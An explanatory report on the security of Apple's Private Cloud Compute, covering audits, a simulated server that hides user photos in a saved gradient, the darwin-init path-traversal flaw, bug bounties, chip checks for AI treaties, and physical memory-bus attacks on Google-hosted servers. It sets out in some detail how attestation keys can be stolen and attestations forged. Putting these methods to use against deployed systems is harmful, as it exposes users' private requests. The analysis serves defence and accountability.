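When outsiders could compare Apple's documents with its running servers, they found a documented check that the servers didn't make. A published description therefore doesn't prove that Apple carries out a step exactly as described. That is a reason for caution about the hardware paragraph, where outsiders can't make the comparison, but it isn't evidence that Apple skips the imaging. Apple has more reason to be careful with a step that protects users' data than with one that limits use of a free service, and EY has tested Apple's controls over certification.

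Dittmar and colleagues also found that PCC's answers didn't depend on earlier requests, as they expected from nodes that delete their data. Their test wouldn't have detected a node that stored requests without using them in its answers.

### A simulated server that keeps a photograph

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox*, by Husain and Nguyen of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, is about hidden storage of this kind. The researchers studied Apple Reference Image, a feature that sends an iPhone's raw camera data to PCC, which checks where the data came from and turns it into a viewable photograph. Outsiders can't load their own programs onto Apple's production nodes, so they built a small software imitation of PCC.

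The researchers wrote two programs for the imitation. Both converted each photograph, but one kept nothing and the other saved a gradient, a set of numbers used to adjust a model during training. Both programs passed the imitation's attestation and log checks, and they returned identical files for all 27 test photographs.

The saved gradient took up only about 48 kilobytes, but the researchers could use it to rebuild the 64 × 64 pixel image the model had received, with an error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ per pixel. The first layer of a neural network can compute *z* = *Wx* + *b*, where *x* is the image. If the gradient for one entry of *b* is *g*, the gradient for the matching row of *W* is *g*·*x*. Dividing *g*·*x* by *g* recovers the image, as long as *g* isn't zero.

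The experiment shows that a phone's check for an approved measurement doesn't establish that the software behaves well. However, the researchers approved both programs themselves. On PCC, Apple would have to publish the program that kept the photographs, and anyone who examined it might notice that it kept them. Outsiders have a better chance of catching dishonest software than a hidden component, because they can download the software. The imitation used an ordinary signing key in place of Apple's security hardware, so it didn't test physical security.

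### A flaw in the start-up software

The most serious of these findings was a flaw in darwin-init, the first ordinary program that runs when a node starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how Drinor Selmanaj found it using Apple's own research tool, the Virtual Research Environment (VRE). Selmanaj is the founder and chief technology officer of Sentry, a security company, according to Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026).

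Darwin-init fetches the node's configuration, then downloads, unpacks and installs packages that contain the operating system and its services. It runs as root, the account with the most power over the system's files. It didn't check the file names inside some kinds of archive when it unpacked them, so a malicious archive could put files outside its intended folder. Two safeguards might have prevented this, but one was an empty function in the published source code, and the other, a check of each package's fingerprint, was optional.

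In the VRE, Selmanaj wrote files as root during start-up and redirected the node's telemetry, the data it reports about its own operation, to a server he controlled. ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the leaked data included response times and the number of tokens (here, pieces of words) processed, but not the text of prompts or answers.

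An attacker also needed a "privileged network position", according to Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw. That probably means control over part of the network around the node, not just an internet connection. GCVE's *FKIE CVE-2026-20685* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. Apple fixed the flaw in PCC Release 5E290.3 by improving how the software validates file paths. It disclosed the flaw in May 2026, more than two months before Sentry published the details.

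A server with this flaw could have had perfect factory images, an intact seal and an untripped switch. The software check at the certificate ceremony wouldn't have stopped it either, because the flawed program was part of releases Apple had approved. MITRE's record lists every release before 5E290.3 as affected, so the flaw was presumably present throughout the audit period covered by Apple (2026), which ended in April 2026. This doesn't contradict EY's opinion, because EY examined how Apple prepares its nodes, not the quality of their code. Sound hardware can ensure that a node starts the approved software, but it can't ensure that the software is free of mistakes.

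This attacker would have come through the network, so locks and access lists at the data center, which limit who can reach the network equipment, would have been more useful than a tamper switch.

The fix fully protects users only once their phones stop accepting the older releases. Until then, someone who controlled a node might be able to start it with a flawed release that still matched the transparency log. Apple's description of the fix doesn't give a date for when phones will stop accepting the older releases.

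### What researchers can reach with Apple's tools

Selmanaj's discovery shows that researchers can use the VRE to check Apple's software. Apple says that most of the node software runs there exactly as it does in a data center. It adapted the start-up process and the kernel (the core of the operating system) for a virtual machine, and it supplies a virtual Secure Enclave. Researchers can start a release, modify it, and send requests to a demonstration model. But the VRE runs on the researcher's own Mac, so researchers can't use it to image a PCC board or open a sealed case.

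Researchers might use Apple's published software, which includes source code for the program that filters a node's logs, to check whether the tamper switch plays any part once the server is running. If a node reads its own switch, its software must contain code for doing so, and if phones are meant to receive the result, the attestation must have a place for it. Finding such code would show that the switch does play a part, but a failure to find it would be less conclusive, because a separate management processor could read the switch. Dittmar and colleagues, who concentrated on users' devices, don't report looking for this code.

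Apple's bug bounty, which pays researchers who report flaws, comes closer to covering physical attacks. When Apple extended the bounty to PCC in October 2024, it named "physical or internal access" as one of three categories. Apple described this as access to internal interfaces that lets someone compromise the system, which fits a technician using a debugging cable better than an attacker altering the hardware. The list of rewards had no entry for physical attacks.

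| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Running any code with any permissions, by remote attack | $1,000,000 |
| Access to request data outside PCC's protected area, by remote attack | $250,000 |
| The same access from a privileged network position | $150,000 |
| Running code that the attestation doesn't cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

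Selmanaj's $150,000 is the most Apple offers for an attack from a privileged network position. Apple also promised to consider any issue that significantly affects PCC, even if it fits no category, so a researcher who defeated the tamper switch could reasonably ask for a reward.

Outside researchers have difficulty getting a server because the PCC research program Apple announced in 2024 offers only software and documents. None appears to have published an inspection of a production node. The photographs from August 2026 come closest, but nobody has established what machine they show. EY's staff or the third-party observer may have seen production nodes, but neither has published a description of one.

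Apple could close much of this gap with a blind trial. An independent laboratory could alter 20 servers, mix them into ordinary deliveries and count how many Apple's staff found. If the staff found all 20, their true catch rate for that kind of alteration would very probably be above 86%, because at 86% the chance of finding all 20 is only about 5%. Apple could publish the result without revealing how the inspection works.

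### Inspection when the owner is the suspect

AI developers similarly want to stop spies from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* suggests encrypting the weights so they can be read only inside a system like PCC. A spy would then have to break the same protections that guard users' requests. Apple's steps would work well here because the server's owner is also the one who wants it to be secure.

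International agreements on AI are harder to verify. If a treaty limited the training of very powerful models, inspectors would need to know what a country's or company's chips were doing. The chips' owner might cheat, so inspectors couldn't rely on its images, switch readings or signature. Researchers have proposed physical checks for this purpose that resemble Apple's, but they don't seem to have used Apple's factory steps as a precedent.

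The most important change is to let inspectors choose what to inspect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers and the data center's operator then give them access. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, the operator has altered 100 of them, and inspectors recognize any altered chip they examine. A random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If the operator chose the 300, it would show the inspectors only unaltered chips.

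If only one chip were altered, the same sample would have a 3% chance of including it. Treaty inspectors could usually tolerate missing it, because one chip can't train a very powerful model. A PCC user has more reason to worry, since one altered server may be enough to expose a request.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates checking chips for tampering as easy if the chips are already tamper-evident. Someone therefore has to make them tamper-evident before they reach the owner, and every party has to trust whoever does it.

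*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one way to build it in. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that enforces the agreed rules. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the keys on both chips, and might also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Nobody could trigger this response remotely, because a country would be unlikely to buy chips that a rival could switch off from abroad. The factories would have to be secured and monitored "to the satisfaction of all relevant parties". With Apple's process, only Apple has to be satisfied, and users can only decide whether to accept the result.

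Treaty inspectors would also have to account for servers that the owner never mentions. A phone only has to check that the node it is about to use has a valid certificate, so an uncertified server that it isn't using doesn't threaten it. For an inspector, that server could be the violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers certificates in which hardware attests to the work a cluster has done, such as training or running a model. Inspectors would still need other ways to find work whose certificates the owner had hidden or deleted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one possibility, which is to compare a data center's electricity use with what its declared chips should need.

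## What carries over to servers in Google's data centers

Apple's hardware steps depend on Apple designing the server and deciding who handles it before it goes into service. In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to machines in Google's data centers that Apple neither builds nor owns. It uses these machines for its most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which a model operates other software, and continues to use its own servers as well.

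Apple says its privacy requirements are "exactly the same" on Google's machines, and users' devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. The hardware is different, though, and so is the evidence that nobody has altered it.

### The chips and what they do

An Intel processor runs the operating system and most of the ordinary programs. Its TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) feature isolates a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the real one, from everything else on the server. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, explains the general method in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The processor encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, using a different key for each virtual machine. It also signs a report listing the software's measurements, the processor model and an identifier unique to that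 processor.

NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics chips (GPUs) do the intensive computation needed to run the model. According to NVIDIA, they encrypt data as it moves between components and can prove they are genuine.

Google's Titan chip oversees how the server starts. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, it sits between the memory chip that stores the start-up software and the parts that run it. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) call Titan a hardware root of trust, meaning a component whose reports are the starting point for other checks.

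Confidential computing normally treats the host, the software that manages the virtual machines, as untrusted. A protected machine is meant to stay private even if someone takes over the host. Apple doesn't rely on this protection alone. It includes the firmware, the host and everything above them in the trusted computing base, so all of that software must be open to inspection and must not give administrators access. Google and Apple built an open-source host to meet these requirements.

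Running only published software on the host and removing administrator access are sensible precautions. ANSSI concluded that confidential computing can't protect data from a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. These restrictions leave that administrator far fewer ways to attack the host over the network, but they don't address attacks by someone with physical access to the server.

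### The hardware safeguards side by side

The table compares what Apple has said about the two kinds of server.

| Safeguard | Apple's own servers | Servers in Google's data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Record of hardware | Inventory of components at the factory | Append-only ledger of all hardware in the fleet |
| Images of components | High-resolution, taken before sealing | Not mentioned |
| Seal and tamper switch | Both, with few details | Not mentioned |
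| Inspection on arrival | Revalidation and five checks before certification | Not mentioned |
| Outside observer | One, unnamed | Not mentioned |
| Root of trust | Apple's Secure Enclave | At least two independent vendors for sensitive components |

The four gaps don't prove that nobody takes these steps, because Apple's announcement is short and Google has its own hardware safeguards. Google's data centers already collect signals that a chassis is open and compare them with rack-door alarms, and Google says its custom motherboards provide some protection against physical attacks. Google also says the servers in its separate Private AI Compute service are hardened against physical theft of data. Those servers use Google's own AI chips, so this doesn't show how Google protects the Intel and NVIDIA machines that Apple uses.

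Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, spoke at the Confidential Computing Summit later in June. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that he set out four levels of security for cloud AI, numbered from zero, and that the top level requires defenses against hardware supply-chain attacks. For the Google servers, the article lists verifiable hardware inventories and multiple roots of trust as those defenses. It doesn't mention imaging or seals.

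Apple advertised its factory steps in 2024, so it would have had good reason to advertise equivalent ones for the servers in Google's data centers. Most likely, Google handles physical security in its own way and Apple relies mainly on the ledger and the two-vendor rule.

### What the ledger shows

Apple calls its ledger "cryptographically verifiable" but doesn't explain the design. Public logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a tree. A program computes a fingerprint of each entry, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. Changing any old entry changes that final fingerprint, so anyone who saved an earlier copy of it can detect the change. In a ledger of 100,000 machines, 17 fingerprints are enough to prove that a particular machine is listed.

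A ledger like this would help catch unlisted servers. If somebody at Google connected an extra machine and installed the approved PCC software on it, the machine's processor would report an identifier that isn't in the ledger, and whoever checked the ledger could reject the machine. The same check would expose a listed server whose processor someone had replaced. If Apple later found an altered server, it could also use the ledger to trace others that joined the fleet at the same time, without worrying that someone had deleted their entries.

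The ledger doesn't show that a listed machine is unaltered. If a technician adds a component that copies data, the server's entry remains accurate. The entry also doesn't show that the machine was sound when it was listed, because that depends on what someone checked before listing it.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* makes a stronger claim for the ledger, saying that Apple tracks every physical component independently of Google's own attestation. Apple's wording would also fit a list of whole servers compiled from Google's records. In that case, the ledger would stop Google from changing those records later, but it wouldn't show whether they were accurate.

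Apple also hasn't said who can read the ledger, or whether a phone checks it before sending a request. If only Apple can read it, the ledger protects users against an unauthorized change by Google or a rogue employee, but gives them no way to check on Apple. Still, Apple hasn't described even a private ledger like this for its own servers.

### Three attacks on server memory

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three target the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its memory modules. The processor encrypts the data that crosses the bus, but the researchers showed that someone with access to the bus can bypass the encryption without breaking the cipher.

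A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail. Besides TDX, the attacks affected Intel's older SGX, which protects individual programs, and SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX.

| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Access to protected data on Intel; a way around attestation on AMD |
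| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and secret keys from protected virtual machines |

TEE.fail matters most here because it works against TDX and DDR5, the memory in current servers. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a statement that a program is running inside a protected virtual machine when it isn't. TEE.fail also shows that such false statements undermine NVIDIA's protection, since a user could believe that a GPU was running in confidential mode when it was running without protection.

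The low prices matter too, because Apple wrote in 2024 that its supply chain should make a hardware attack at scale prohibitively expensive. The equipment for an attack on the memory bus costs almost nothing by a spy agency's standards, so the main expense is getting to the server.

Intel and AMD responded that they don't promise protection against physical attacks like these. ANSSI says hardware vendors generally take this position and also exclude attacks on their own supply chains. It advises customers who fear a targeted attack by their cloud provider to choose a provider they trust, or to use their own hardware and protect it physically. Apple uses and physically protects its own servers, but when it uses Google's, it is closer to relying on a provider it trusts.

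### Would a second vendor help?

If a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires its software attestation to rest on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. How much this helps depends on what an attacker does with access to the memory bus.

Suppose an attacker buys a used Intel server, extracts its attestation key at home and tries to pass the machine off as a PCC node. The two-vendor rule should stop this, because the attacker would also need a valid statement from a second vendor. The ledger should stop it too, if someone checks the processor's identifier against it. The attacker would then have to target a listed server inside one of Google's buildings, which is much harder than attacking a machine at home.

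If the attacker does steal a key from a listed server, the second vendor's statement still helps, provided the two statements are tied to the same machine. Otherwise, the attacker could combine a forged Intel statement with a genuine statement from an untouched server. Apple hasn't explained how it ties the two statements together.

The rule doesn't stop an attacker who takes data or keys from memory without changing the software. Both vendors' chips would still correctly report that the server was running an approved release. Apple's control of the host may help, because the published attacks also relied on control of software on the target machine, and a modified host should fail attestation. It isn't known whether someone could adapt the attacks to work without that control.

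Apple keeps the keys covered by a node's attestation in a separate confidential virtual machine isolated from outside input. This protects the keys from a bug in the program that reads incoming requests. It offers less protection against a tap on the memory bus if both virtual machines use the same server's memory modules.

Stolen keys would also weaken target diffusion. In the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 nodes, an attacker who took a decryption key from one Google server's memory and copied the encrypted traffic could read 0.5% of requests, instead of the 0.01% that the server receives.

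### When the second vendor owns the building

Google both makes the Titan chip and runs the data centers. This hardly matters if the attacker is a rogue technician or an outsider, who probably can't make Titan sign false statements. But if users worry about Google itself, or about a government that can compel it to cooperate, one of the supposedly independent vendors is the suspect. Intel's root of trust would still be independent, but Google's staff would have the physical access that the TEE.fail attack requires.

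Apple doesn't specify which two vendors vouch for which component. Intel and NVIDIA together would give more assurance against Google than Intel and Google's own Titan chip. InfoQ goes too far in writing that compromising a single vendor isn't enough to break the chain, at least if that vendor is Google, which has physical access to the servers.

InfoQ also quotes a systems architect, Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what would happen if Google had to comply with a government request that Apple would not have faced. The encryption and attestation should prevent Google from handing over users' requests in readable form. But a government could order Google to let someone into a server room. Apple hasn't disclosed which of Google's regions it uses, so users can't tell which governments might be able to give that order.

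*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out that the extension adds independent roots of trust, but also more firmware, attestation systems and supply chains that users have to trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two vendors has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year and that the failures are independent. The chance that both fail is 0.04%, and the chance that at least one fails is about 4%. The two-vendor rule reduces the risk of forged attestations, which require both to fail, but not the risk from a flaw in a chip that handles readable data, where one failure is enough.

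### Do the attacks work on Apple's chips?

None of the three teams tested Apple's chips, and their attacks don't transfer directly because they depend on reaching the wiring between the processor and separate memory modules. Apple's M-series chips have their memory in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to get inside the package without destroying it. This would take far more skill and better equipment, although Apple's threat model includes attackers who have both.

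NVIDIA's largest Blackwell chips for data centers also keep their memory in the package. The RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell product that Google offers for confidential computing, has separate memory chips on its circuit board. Apple and its partners mention only "Blackwell", so it isn't clear which design handles users' requests.

Apple doesn't mention imaging or a tamper switch for the servers in Google's data centers, where both would be especially useful. On an ordinary Intel server, a careful photograph should show a device between the board and a memory module. Installing one normally requires opening the case, which a tamper switch should register.

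### How far the rollout has got

Apple said in June that the protections on Google's servers would be completed gradually during a summer preview. It didn't say which ones were missing at the start, so people who tried the preview couldn't know whether the ledger or the two-vendor rule was already in force.

In July, Apple added a prompt that asks for permission before an AI feature sends data to Google Cloud, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026). With the prompt, users learn that a request may leave Apple's data centers, but they get no help judging the hardware. The system had not notified users when it chose between the device and PCC.

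By mid-September, the public release of iOS 27 had replaced the preview. Scott (2026), in *Hedy AI Brings Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Private Cloud Compute To Its Meeting Assistant*, reported that a meeting app offered PCC as an option on iPhones at the launch. Apple doesn't appear to have announced that the full protections are in place, and the end of the preview doesn't prove that they are.

Apple gave its promised talk on the design in June. It had also promised to update the Security Guide "later this year". ConductAtlas detected edits to the guide's front page in July and August. It described the July edit as a clearer presentation of eight design principles, with no mention of Google, and rated the August edit low in severity and neutral for users. Neither edit sounds like the promised account of a new kind of server, though Apple could have added pages that a record of the front page wouldn't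 show.

The research program may eventually provide better evidence. Apple plans to give researchers access to live PCC nodes on Google Cloud in a special research mode, whereas the research tools it released in 2024 run a virtual node on the researcher's own Mac. Researchers could then examine attestations from real Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips, though they still couldn't look inside the case. They might also be able to test whether attestations from different vendors are tied to one machine.

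EY's latest published audit doesn't cover these servers, because the audit period ended before Apple announced the extension. The next report on Apple's quarterly schedule would cover the period to the end of July and could include the extension's first weeks. But Apple would have to change the system description it gives EY. That description defines the trusted computing base as Apple's own chip and its software, and it doesn't list Google among the companies that provide physical security.
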